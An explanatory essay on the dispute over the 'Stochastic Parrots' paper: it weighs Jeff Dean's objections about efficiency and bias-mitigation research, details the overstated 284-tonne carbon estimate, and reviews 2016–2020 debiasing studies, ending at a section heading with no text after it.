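# The dispute over the claims of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper: Jeff Dean's objections and the responses

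## What the paper argued and what Google said it left out

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is a research paper about the risks of large language models, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots. Its authors presented it in March 2021 at an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Three months earlier, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told his staff that a draft was not good enough to publish because it ignored research on energy efficiency and on reducing bias. The episode is best known because Timnit Gebru, a co-author, lost her job at Google during it, but readers can check Dean's two complaints separately against the paper and the research of the time.

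### Language models in 2020

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) uses "language model" for any system that learns by predicting a word, or a piece of one, from the text before it or around it. Engineers had used such systems in speech recognition and translation software since the 1980s. The models became much larger after Google researchers introduced the Transformer, a neural network design, in 2017. Earlier designs had stopped gaining much from extra size, but Transformers kept improving with more text and more parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Google's BERT (2018) had 340 million parameters and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and learned from 570 gigabytes.

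Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, described how a model that had learned to predict missing words could by then also answer questions about a passage or summarise it, tasks for which programmers had previously had to train separate software. Google had a financial interest in these models. It used BERT in its search engine and rented out the computing power that other companies needed to train and run their own models.

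The paper began in September 2020, when Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, asked Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of these models. Bender had not, and the two decided to collaborate. According to Tom Simonite's account in WIRED, the fullest available (Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*), Bender brought in a graduate student and Gebru brought in four Google colleagues, including her co-lead Margaret Mitchell. The published version lists only four authors, one of them as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to a note at the end, seven people did the work, but some were required by their employer to remove their names.

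"Stochastic Parrots" reports no new experiments. It bases its argument on a survey of other people's findings, so a complaint about missing literature is more serious than it would be for a paper that reports its own measurements.

### The paper's argument

Bender and her co-authors begin with the energy and money that large language models require. For the energy used in training, they rely on a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, including its estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one training procedure, which Dean and others corrected in April 2021. Strubell and colleagues also estimated that a very small gain in translation quality (0.1 points on BLEU, a standard score) cost about $150,000 in computing. Bender and her co-authors add that running a widely used model to answer users may cost more in the long run than training it did. Their main point is that people in the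 Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan bear the effects of climate change, while nobody builds comparable models for their languages, Dhivehi and Sudanese Arabic. They also argue that high costs shut out researchers without large budgets.

"Stochastic Parrots" also argues that even a very large collection of web pages, used as training text, does not represent humanity well. Internet access is uneven, and developers collect text from particular parts of the internet. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by following links from the forum site Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Developers then filter what they collect. One widely used collection leaves out every page that contains any of about 400 "bad words", most of them sexual, and so also loses pages that gay and transgender people write for one another.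 The text is also fixed once collected, so it will not reflect later changes in how people talk about, say, police violence. "Stochastic Parrots" calls the result of collecting more text than anyone can describe "documentation debt". It recommends setting aside a budget for documentation at the start and gathering no more text than the budget covers.

"Stochastic Parrots" cites a substantial body of work on bias. Researchers had found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and that GPT-family models could produce abusive sentences from harmless prompts. The paper also argues that such tests cannot find every bias. Automatic toxicity scorers make errors, such as giving higher scores to sentences that merely mention a marginalised group. Testers also have to know beforehand which groups to test for, and most existing studies had started from categories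 in American law, such as race and gender.

The fourth part concerns wasted research effort. Models were beating one test of language understanding after another, and researchers were spending much of their time on this work. In the paper's sample from three leading conferences since 2018, about 26% of papers cited BERT. Bender had argued earlier, with Alexander Koller, that language pairs forms with meanings, and that a system trained only on forms cannot learn the meanings. On this view, high scores come from cues in the test questions, and studies that removed such cues seemed to support this. So the field might be getting no closer to machines that understand language, while neglecting approaches that need less data. This is the paper's boldest claim, and the one most vulnerable to later developments because it rests on a theoretical argument about every possible model of this type.

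The title comes from the fifth part. "Stochastic Parrots" argues there that a language model stitches together forms it has seen according to their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) It says that people habitually read intention into fluent text, so they supply the meaning themselves and may trust text that no one is accountable for. One of its examples is other researchers' finding that GPT-3 could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, which an extremist group might use to fill its message boards. Another is from 2017, when Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The paper also cites evidence that larger models reveal personal details from their training text more readily than smaller ones.

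"Stochastic Parrots" asks researchers to count environmental and financial costs before starting, choose data carefully, imagine in advance how a project might fail and whom it might hurt, and look for methods that do not depend on ever more text. It does not call for a ban on large language models. It discusses their benefits only briefly, mainly in a passage on automatic captions for deaf people, where the authors suggest there may be other ways to improve captions.

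### The draft that Google reviewed

Google's reviewers read a draft from the autumn of 2020 that differs from the published paper. The published version discusses Switch-C, a Google model from January 2021 with 1.57 trillion parameters, and its footnotes cite web pages accessed on 18 and 21 January. The draft had 128 references, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, which drew on a copy from Bender. The published version has 158.

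Press quotations from the draft allow a partial comparison with the published version. The draft, as VentureBeat quoted it, described a method that relies on datasets too large to document as "inherently risky". The published version puts this more mildly, stating that those who rely on such datasets "risk incurring documentation debt". It also drops the words "first and foremost" from a sentence describing most language technology as built for people who already have the most privilege. Other passages did not change, including the plea to put energy efficiency first and the question of whether the tests had led researchers "down the garden path". The argument seems to have stayed much the same, with softer phrasing and more citations.

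This makes Dean's complaints harder to check. Some studies in the published reference list may have been added after he complained. If a study isn't on that list, it was probably missing from the draft too, though authors sometimes cut references.

### Dean's email of 3 December 2020

In late November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google disclosed who had reviewed the work and how, and wrote that she would otherwise leave at a later date. Google ended her employment immediately, on 2 December. Kacholia also cited an email Gebru had sent to an internal list criticising the company. Google maintains that Gebru resigned, but she says it fired her.

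Dean gave his reasons to the research staff the next day, and Platformer published the full text in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. One procedural complaint was that the authors shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, when Google required two weeks, and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. Dean acknowledged that someone had approved the submission. Vice dates the request for approval to 7 October and the approval to 8 October. It also reports that a group of Google employees found that most internal reviews took place right before the deadline and 41% after it. If those figures are right, Google seldom kept to its two-week rule.

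Dean's substantive objections take up two sentences. He wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". On the environmental impact of large models, he said it "disregarded subsequent research showing much greater efficiencies", and on bias in language models, he said it "didn't take into account recent research to mitigate these issues". He named no study, author or figure for either point, so nobody outside the review could tell in December 2020 which papers he had in mind, or whether he meant that the draft omitted such work or gave it too little weight.

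Simonite reports that Dean raised the first of these so often inside Google that some researchers joked his tombstone would read "I have an objection to Parrots section three". Section three covers environmental and financial cost.

### The internal review document

The email was based on a written review, which Google has not published. Outsiders know its contents only from Gebru's memory and the notes she took at the time. Kacholia gave the review to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, and told him to read it to her but not send it. According to Simonite, the reviewers complained that the authors had treated topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture. They asserted that Google had "engineered" all its own uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls the paper described, and they proposed no specific edits.

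These objections differ from the ones in Dean's email. They mainly concern tone and the reputation of Google's products, and Simonite mentions no missing studies. Gebru could only listen to the document, so she may not have noted down any that were raised. It is unclear whether the gaps in the literature were the reviewers' main concern or the easiest part of their case to defend in public.

Gebru spent Thanksgiving Day writing a six-page answer asking how she might revise the paper. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she had kept asking whether Google wanted her to add a section or take one out. Gebru said Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names. Simonite also reports that Google attributed the secrecy to managers' fear that Gebru would spread the feedback around the company.

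### The first replies

Gebru and Bender both pointed to the length of the reference list. That is a weak answer by itself, since a list of 128 works can still omit important ones. The draft's contents are better evidence. According to MIT Technology Review, the draft mentioned several efforts to reduce the size of language models and the computation they need, and others to measure their bias, and argued that these were not enough. Dean's word "disregarded" was therefore too strong if he meant all research on efficiency, but he may have meant ways of saving energy other than making models smaller. The draft's references answer his complaint about bias less well, because he was complaining about research on reducing bias, which is separate from research on measuring it.

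Colleagues questioned the standard Google had applied. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. Dean partly addressed this in the version of his email he later put online, adding that Google aimed to match the rigour of peer-reviewed journals. But journal referees usually ask authors to add missing citations, and Bender told MIT Technology Review that she was "very open to seeing what other references we ought to be including". Gebru had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers, including builders of language models and people she expected to disagree, and still meant to work through their comments before release. Even if Dean was right about the gaps, they were a better reason to revise the paper than to withdraw it.

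Several outside readers did not see why the paper was controversial. Simonite reports that an academic who saw it after its submission called it "middle of the road". *Stochastic parrots*, a June 2021 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, described the published version as "bland and uncontroversial", but cautioned that Simonite's sources seemed to come mainly from Gebru's and Mitchell's side. Kahn noted that much of the criticism was already in print, some of it in OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3. These accounts make it harder to see the draft as scandalously below standard, but they do not settle whether it left out particular studies. The conference's decision to accept the paper does not settle that either, because the authors kept revising it into January.

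Others found the paper one-sided, and Bender answered them in February 2021 in Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper*. She said that she and her co-authors had not set out to compare the risks of language models with the benefits. Most work in the field already dwelt on the benefits, she said, and they wanted to gather the risks in one place. She added that nobody can weigh the two in general, because the balance depends on what a model is for. This is a fair defence against the charge of neglecting benefits, but a weaker one against Dean, who objected that the paper left out research that might reduce the risks. In the draft's introduction, as quoted by MIT Technology Review, Bender and her co-authors ask whether developers have thought enough about the risks and about "strategies to mitigate these risks", so such research was relevant to the question they had set themselves.

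## The efficiency objection and the disputed carbon estimate

Dean's complaint about efficiency is partly right, at least about the published paper. Bender and colleagues do discuss ways to shrink a trained model, including distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and quantization, which stores each of a model's numbers with less precision. DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT, has 66 million parameters, about a fifth of BERT's. They accept that these smaller models sometimes perform as well as the original, but object that developers still need a lot of data and computing to hold the large model and shrink it.

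In its section on costs, "Stochastic Parrots" supports "green AI", a proposal to judge research on its efficiency as well as its accuracy, and cites online tools for measuring an experiment's energy use. It repeats advice to run experiments where the electricity is cleaner. It also suggests that, for a widely used model, spending more energy on training may make sense if each answer then takes less.

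"Stochastic Parrots" does not discuss chips designed for machine learning or data centres that use little energy for cooling. It also lists Google's GShard, with 600 billion parameters, and the larger Switch-C without mentioning that both are sparsely activated, meaning that each piece of text passes through only a small part of the network. Such a model needs much less computation than its size suggests. The omission matters because the paper's introduction includes the premise that "environmental impact scales with model size".

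The main carbon figure in the paper's cost section, 284 tonnes, was about 88 times too high for the computation whose emissions it estimated. This is a worse problem than the objection in Dean's email, which did not mention the error.

### How Strubell's team reached 284 tonnes

The figure comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), in which Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum wanted to show language researchers what resources their experiments used. They ran several models on their own machines for up to a day each, recorded the power draw, and multiplied it by the training times that the models' developers had published.

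Their largest number concerns something they did not run. Google researchers had used neural architecture search, an automated search through many network designs, to look for a better Transformer. So, Liang and Le (2019), in *The Evolved Transformer*, reported that the search took 979 million training steps in all. Strubell's team converted this into carbon as follows:

- **Time:** The large version of the original Transformer needs 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight P100s, a graphics processor (GPU) made by Nvidia. At that rate, 979 million steps take 274,120 hours.
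- **Power:** They put the draw of the eight P100s, with the computer around them, at 1,515 watts. Over 274,120 hours that comes to about 415,400 kilowatt-hours (kWh).
- **Overheads:** A data centre also uses energy for cooling and other support. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. The global average in 2018 was 1.58, which raises the total to 656,347 kWh.
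- **Carbon:** The average American kilowatt-hour produced 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide. The result is 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes.

The same table has a second row for the same search run on one TPU, Google's own machine-learning chip. That row gives 32,623 hours but no carbon figure, because Google had not published how much power a TPU draws. The GPU row is based on the large version of the Transformer and the TPU row on the small "base" version, so the gap between them is much larger than the difference in chip speed. Eight GPUs running for 274,120 hours make about 2.2 million GPU-hours, 67 times the number of TPU-hours, but Google later measured a TPU of that generation as only four or five times faster than a P100 GPU on these models.

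### Google's correction

In April 2021 Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, recalculated the figure from Google's own records. Dean was one of the authors, and so were the three researchers who had run the search. Their formula has the same ingredients:

Energy (kWh) = hours × number of processors × average watts per processor × PUE ÷ 1000

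Emissions (tonnes) = energy × kilograms of CO2e per kWh ÷ 1000

(CO2e, carbon dioxide equivalent, expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.) The search had run for 6.8 days on 200 TPUs, each drawing 208 watts on average, in a Georgia data centre with a PUE of 1.10. The local grid emitted 0.431 kg per kWh that month. So:

6.8 × 24 × 200 × 208 × 1.10 ÷ 1000 ≈ 7,500 kWh

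7,500 × 0.431 ÷ 1000 ≈ 3.2 tonnes

Most of the gap, a factor of 18.7, comes from overestimating how much computation the search needed. Strubell's team had assumed that the search trained full-size models, but it used what Google now called a proxy task, a smaller version of the real job. Each candidate was the size of the base Transformer, which takes 2.3 times less computation per step, and it processed one chip's worth of text at a time instead of eight. Correcting only this, while keeping the P100s, the average data centre and the average grid, reduces the estimate from 284 tonnes to 15.2.

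More efficient hardware and a more efficient data centre account for the remaining factor of about 5. The TPUs did 3.3 times as much work per unit of energy on this job, and the Georgia data centre's lower overheads cut energy use by another factor of 1.4. The 2019 estimate may have been too low in one respect, because it assumed that each P100 drew 189 watts, while Google measured 296 watts when training the large Transformer.

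Outsiders can check the most important part, the factor of 18.7, against published papers, but not the power readings or the length of the run.

Patterson and colleagues also argued that the search had reduced emissions overall. Google used the resulting design, the Evolved Transformer, for a chatbot called Meena, and they calculated that this saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions in training, about 15 times what the search had produced.

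### How "Stochastic Parrots" used the figure

Bender and colleagues write that Strubell's team "trained" a large Transformer with neural architecture search, emitting an estimated 284 tonnes of CO2. In fact, Strubell's team only estimated, from outside Google, the emissions of a one-time search that Google ran over about 15,000 candidate designs. Training the medium-sized model that the search found takes about 30 kWh on Google's chips, compared with 7,500 kWh for the search.

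The mistake is understandable, because the table on the first page of Strubell's paper lists the 626,155 pounds under the heading "Training one model (GPU)". But Bender and her co-authors compared the number with the 5 tonnes that an average person emits in a year, so their readers would naturally take it as the emissions from training one large model.

"Stochastic Parrots" also cites a figure of $150,000 for a tiny gain in translation quality, which comes from the TPU row of the same study. The 284 tonnes come from the GPU row, which lists a computing cost of $0.9 million to $3.2 million. The paper's cost section therefore combines the price of one version of the search with the emissions of a much larger one.

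They also used a number that Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum had since revised. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research* (2020) halved the estimate for the search to 313,078 pounds, or 142 tonnes, because Amazon, the largest cloud provider, now reported that half its electricity was renewable. The revision did not account for the proxy task, so the figure was still far too high.

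### What the correction leaves standing

The Google study by Patterson and colleagues also supports the case against large models, because it calculates the energy use and emissions from training five of them, as Strubell had suggested. In the study's figures below, emissions are based on the electricity grid, before subtracting any clean energy the company had bought.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Share used for each piece of text | Energy (MWh) | CO2e (tonnes) |
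|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer search | 0.064 per candidate | 100% | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| T5 | 11 | 100% | 86 | 47 |
| Meena | 2.6 | 100% | 232 | 96 |
| GShard | 619 | 0.25% | 24 | 4.8 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,500 | 0.10% | 179 | 72 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 100% | 1,287 | 552 |

Patterson's team estimated that training GPT-3 emitted nearly twice the disputed 284 tonnes. OpenAI supplied the power draw and computing speed, but the team had to assume that the electricity came from an average American grid. Bender and her co-authors could not have cited this estimate, because it came out a month after their paper. But it supports their argument better than the 284 tonnes did, since it is larger and covers the training of the best-known language model of the day rather than a one-time search.

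The table gives much less support to the idea that environmental impact scales with size. Meena used more energy than Switch Transformer, which has over 500 times as many parameters. GShard has more than three times GPT-3's parameters and used about a fiftieth of the energy. Dean's objection is strongest here, since Google had described GShard publicly in 2020 and Bender and her co-authors included it in their own table.

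Still, sparse activation alone does not cut energy use fifty-fold. GShard only translates, whereas GPT-3 handles many kinds of text, and the two had very different amounts of training. By the study's figures, GShard needed about 24 times less computation, and its chips did roughly twice as much work per unit of energy. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) offers a fairer comparison. GLaM, a sparsely activated Google model from 2021, outscored GPT-3 and took 2.8 times less energy to train, though part of that saving came from newer chips. Training GLaM still took 456 megawatt-hours.

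The two sides agree on other points. Patterson and his co-authors say that most companies spend more energy running models than training them, as "Stochastic Parrots" had suggested, and that expensive training shuts out many researchers. The two sides differ about how much this matters. GPT-3's training emitted about as much as three round trips by a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York, and the four large Google models in the table would together have used less than 0.005% of the company's electricity in 2019.

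### What anyone could have known in late 2020

The correction came out more than four months after Dean's email, so it cannot be the published research that he said "Stochastic Parrots" disregarded. He may have meant GShard, or a 2020 study in *Science* by Eric Masanet and colleagues, which found that the world's data centres used only 6% more energy in 2018 than in 2010 while doing 550% more computing. Patterson's team cites both. Bender and Gebru would not have learned from either that the 284-tonne estimate was wrong.

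A very careful reader might have worked out which model size the search used. According to So and colleagues, training takes 10 hours in the base size on a single TPU, "as we do in our search". But in the same passage they say they "could not find a proxy task that gave adequate signal". They meant a smaller set of sentences or a shortened training run, whereas Google's 2021 study used "proxy task" to refer to the small model size. A reader in 2019 could reasonably have concluded that the search used no proxy task. Google's *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (2019) added to the confusion by calling translation a "proxy" for language tasks in general.

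The amount of text per step was even harder to find. So and colleagues' February 2019 preprint gives only a total of about 870,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the conference version gives 4,096 tokens per chip. Strubell's team published in June 2019 and may have worked from the preprint.

At least one public critic also missed the error. In CleanTechnica's *No, Machine Learning Does Not Have A Huge Carbon Debt* (2019), Michael Barnard argued that the search had emitted about 10 tonnes. He treated Google's electricity as almost entirely renewable but kept the energy estimate of 656,347 kWh.

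The people best placed to spot the mistake worked at Google. If the internal reviewers knew about it, they could easily have helped by telling Gebru, but no published account of the review mentions them doing so. Bender and her co-authors are more clearly at fault for misdescribing the estimate than for relying on it, since it was peer-reviewed and nobody had publicly corrected it on this point.

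Google's 2021 study does not cite "Stochastic Parrots", although VentureBeat connected the two when it reported the findings. The 2022 article cites the paper as one of several that had relied on Strubell's estimate, and calls the figure's spread "understandable".

### Strubell's reply

Strubell answered Dean in a Twitter thread that survives in an undated copy and cites work from 2022. Strubell, who was a graduate student in 2019, defended the estimate as "completely reasonable given the information we had available" that year. Strubell granted that Dean's numbers are "technically more correct", but said this was mainly because he had proprietary data, such as the carbon intensity of Google's data centres.

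That example does not work because Google's private knowledge of its grid changed the figure by less than 1%. Strubell's team had used 0.954 pounds (0.433 kg) of CO2 per kWh, and the Georgia figure was 0.431 kg.

The TPU's power draw was secret, and it affects the factor of 3.3 for hardware. In their 2020 paper, Strubell and colleagues noted that many cloud providers reported a PUE below 1.2, but they chose to keep 1.58 because machine-learning hardware runs hotter. Calculating the factor of 18.7 required no secret data, since the figure of 15.2 tonnes follows from published descriptions and Strubell's own assumptions about chips, overheads and grid. A better defence is that Google had described the search badly. Patterson and his co-authors concede this, writing that the necessary details were "scattered in several subsections".

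Strubell made a somewhat different case in late 2023 on the podcast episode *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models* (Bender and Hanna, 2023). Strubell pointed out that the 2019 table left the TPU rows blank and stated which hardware and grid it assumed. This rebuts the charge of misreporting Google's chips, but not the error about the size of the models. Strubell also said, fairly, that being wrong about one search does not prove Google's wider claims. Bender thought the exact size of the environmental impact mattered less than its being "big enough that we need to think about it". She also said her paper had added little to Strubell's research beyond the point about who suffers the damage.

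Strubell also objects to how Dean and Patterson behaved. According to the thread, they used their seniority to pressure a junior researcher, and Dean kept raising the old estimate when it was barely relevant. Strubell worked part-time at Google from 2020 and says that dealing with the two men contributed to the decision to leave, but gives no details, so outsiders cannot judge the claim. Dean did have a reason to keep raising the estimate, because other people kept repeating it. By 2022 more than 1,250 papers had cited Strubell's study, and one group had extrapolated from it to predict that training a single future model would emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

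### The "five cars"

Strubell's 2019 table also listed the lifetime emissions of an average car, 126,000 pounds including fuel. Estimated emissions from the search were about five times that. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, describes how the comparison spread. One of the 2019 authors posted the table on Twitter, news outlets picked it up, and "five cars" came to be cited as the emissions from training any AI model. The 2019 paper had given 26 pounds for the smallest training job it examined. In April 2025, Luccioni's team found that 9% of 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use still repeated the "five cars" claim.

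Luccioni and her co-authors rightly say that developers run such searches rarely and reuse the results, and that training some later models has emitted far more carbon than five cars. But they blame readers for taking the number out of context and do not mention the proxy task. Even someone who understood that the figure described a one-time search on average hardware would have been misled by a factor of 18.7.

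### Gross and net emissions

Google's own comparisons also need care because they sometimes mix gross and net emissions. Gross emissions are those of the grid that supplies a data centre, while net emissions are what remains after subtracting clean energy the company has bought. Patterson's team subtracted only clean energy bought on the same local grid and in the same hour. At Google's Iowa data centre, which has wind contracts, this subtraction lowered the emissions figure from 0.478 to 0.080 kg per kWh.

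The 88-fold correction does not depend on whether emissions are counted as gross or net, because the two were the same in Georgia when the search ran. The distinction does affect a larger correction in Patterson (2022). *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* puts the emissions from training the Evolved Transformer at 2.4 kg, which makes the "five cars" figure 120,000 times too high. The 2.4 kg matches the 2021 study's net figure for Iowa. Because the "five cars" figure is a gross estimate, it should be compared with the gross figure for Iowa, 14.3 kg, which would still make it about 20,000 times too high.

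Google also uses a looser method. Since 2017 it has bought as much renewable energy each year as it consumes, regardless of where or when that energy was generated. Patterson and colleagues wrote that, on this basis, the remaining impact of its training "is zero even today". Sasha Luccioni objected on the 2023 podcast that a data centre in a coal region still runs on coal, and that the purchases are "just accounting". "Stochastic Parrots" makes a related argument, that clean energy used by data centres is not available for other purposes. Patterson's team replied that long-term contracts pay for new wind and solar farms, so the supply is not fixed. This is a good answer if the farms would not have been built without the contracts, a condition that Patterson's team calls essential for carbon offsets.

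The claim of zero looks weaker in light of later reporting. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Google's data-centre emissions had risen 13% in the previous year. Dean said at the magazine's conference that AI was getting more blame than it deserved, and that some of the clean energy Google had arranged would not come online for several years.

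## The objection about research on reducing bias

Dean's second complaint is stronger than his first. By autumn 2020, researchers had published several ways to reduce bias in language software and measured how well they worked. The published version of "Stochastic Parrots" reports none of those results, although it cites some of the studies that contain them. Many of the results would have supported the authors' pessimism, so the omission weakens their survey more than their argument.

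### Removing gender from word embeddings

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, computed from the other words that tend to appear nearby. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied embeddings of 300 numbers each, computed from Google News articles. Subtracting one embedding from another captures how the two words are related, so "man" minus "woman" comes out close to both "king" minus "queen" and "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

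A word's gender bias, on this approach, is how far it leans along the line between "she" and "he":

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. A result of zero means the word is equally close to both. The remedy subtracts the part of each neutral word's embedding that lies along this line, so that "nurse" is equally close to both, and leaves words such as "queen" unchanged.

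Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the bias remains after this treatment. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender bias before treatment, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them, and tested whether it could predict the original bias of the other 4,000, male or female. It was correct 98.3% of the time with the original embeddings and 88.9% with the treated ones, compared with 50% by chance. A newer method, which pushes gender into a single removable number during training, removed less of the bias, and the classifier was still correct 96.5% of the time. After the first treatment, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that sorts job applications could therefore still learn to favour men.

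Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the reviewed draft, had helped develop a debiasing method in 2018. Gonen and Goldberg expected that method to have the same weakness, though they did not test it.

### Retraining on altered text

Other researchers changed the text that the software learns from. In counterfactual data augmentation, they copied sentences that mention men or women, swapped the gender in the copies, and trained the software on both versions.

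In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested two ways to reduce gender bias in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The program used ELMo, a 2018 language model whose training text had three times as many male pronouns as female ones. One test sentence was "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake". On the harder sentences, the program scored 79.1 out of 100 when the right answer fitted the stereotype and 49.5 when it did not. After the program was also trained on gender-swapped text, it scored 65.9 and 64.9, which almost closed the gap and left the average score about the same. The second method, which averaged the representations of each sentence and its gender-swapped twin without retraining the program, left a gap of 11 to 14 points.

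Webster, Wang and colleagues retrained the language model itself in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020). This may well be the research Dean had in mind, since all nine authors worked at Google and published it that October. Besides swapping genders, they tried increasing dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. They thought this might weaken the associations a model learns between words. In the first three rows below, zero would mean no gendered pattern.

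| Test of BERT's large version | Untreated | More dropout | Gender-swapped text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking "she" to professions with more women | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Rating "a woman" as more similar than "a man" to "a nurse" | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Gender gap when guessing professions from online biographies | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy at resolving pronouns | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The first two rows show improvements on artificial sentences. Neither method helped with the biographies, the only bias test that used real text, though Webster and colleagues warn that mislabelled examples make that test hard to interpret. Swapping helped most on tests built from the same list of gendered words that had guided the swaps. Still, when the researchers swapped only first names beginning with A to M, a measure of bias on names from N to Z also fell, from 2.5 to 2.0 in the best case.

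Another drawback of gender-swapping is that it required training BERT again from the start, which took 36 hours on a large group of Google's chips. *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings* (2021) favours adjusting a finished model for this reason. Extra dropout needed only 3.5 more hours of training, but it reduced accuracy more.

### Steering and filtering output

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, tested ways to reduce abusive text from a small version of GPT-2. They gave the model 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, generated 25 continuations of each, and scored them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer. The table shows how often an opening led to at least one continuation that counted as toxic.

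| Remedy | How it works | After a harmless opening | After a toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48% | 88% |
| Word filter | Blocks a list of swearwords and slurs | 43% | 81% |
| Vocabulary shifting | Makes words associated with harmless text more likely | 39% | 80% |
| Further training | Continues training on non-toxic web pages | 23% | 59% |
| PPLM | Uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text | 17% | 49% |

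PPLM may have led partly because it had fewer chances to produce a toxic result. It took 14 seconds to generate each continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for the untreated model, so the researchers generated only 10 continuations per opening and used a tenth of the openings. Gehman and colleagues concluded that "no current method is failsafe".

### What the published paper does with this research

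In their section on how models encode bias, Bender and colleagues cite Gehman and colleagues for the finding that harmless prompts can lead to toxic text, but do not mention the remedies. They also cite Zhao and colleagues for the bias, but not for the method that nearly removed the gap. Another of their sources on bias, *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas, 2019), discusses both debiasing and the objection that gender information survives it.

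The 158 references do not include the Bolukbasi, Gonen or Webster studies. Leaving the Webster study out of the draft is easy to excuse, because it came out in the month the authors submitted their paper, but the omission is harder to excuse in the version they were still revising in January. Ben Hutchinson and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, whom VentureBeat named among the draft's authors, had written a 2020 paper with Webster on bias against disabled people, and Bender and colleagues cite that paper.

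"Stochastic Parrots" mentions controlled generation, the family of methods that includes PPLM, only in a footnote. The footnote cites systems that produce headlines, news comments and chatbot replies. The paper argues that guiding a model towards a style or topic does not give it an intention to communicate, and does not discuss using such methods to reduce abuse.

Leaving out the remedies is odd, because some of the results would have supported the argument of "Stochastic Parrots". Gehman and colleagues based their word filter on the same list of "bad words" that "Stochastic Parrots" criticises developers for using, and it barely reduced toxic output. They also found that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text were toxic, even though OpenAI had filtered it with a blocklist. In an open copy built without this blocklist, only 2.1% were toxic. "Stochastic Parrots" thanks three of Gehman's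 co-authors for comments or discussion, so its authors were in touch with people who knew these results well.

### The paper's case against after-the-fact fixes

Bender and colleagues do give reasons to doubt that developers can repair a model after training it on unsuitable text. One is that automatic toxicity scorers make mistakes. Gehman's team found some support for this when they compared Perspective's scores with their own judgements. The correlation was 0.83 for human-written text, but only 0.65 for text generated by GPT-2. Some of the measured improvement could therefore be scoring error, though error alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 48% to 23%.

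"Stochastic Parrots" also argues that auditors can find bias only against groups they already know to test for. The Google study, for example, covers only men and women and relies on lists of gendered words. Dropout does not target any particular group, but researchers still have to choose one to test whether it worked.

Word filters also remove pages by gay and transgender people, including ones that reclaim slurs, and they miss abuse that uses no banned word. "Stochastic Parrots" gives the example of describing a woman's account of sexism as a "tantrum". Gehman and colleagues similarly warned that filtering with Perspective could remove text by African American writers.

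The paper's last argument is political. Men and women differ over what counts as sexual harassment online, so any automatic definition will match some people's views and not others'.

These are good reasons to think that nobody can certify a model as free of bias. But Dean's complaint was that the paper neglected research on reducing bias, and a method can halve toxic output without catching every case. "Stochastic Parrots" asks in its abstract "what paths are available for mitigating those risks?", so readers could fairly expect an account of what researchers had already tried. Its answer is to choose and document the training text carefully from the start, which does not help a developer who already has a biased model. Gehman's results partly support this approach, since further training on cleaner text was among the most effective remedies.

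VentureBeat's *In firing Timnit Gebru, Google puts commercial interests ahead of ethics* called Dean's argument "disingenuous", just after citing research that had found strong stereotypes in BERT, GPT-2 and other models. That research shows the problem was still unsolved in 2020, but not that "Stochastic Parrots" covered the attempts to solve it.

### Results since 2020

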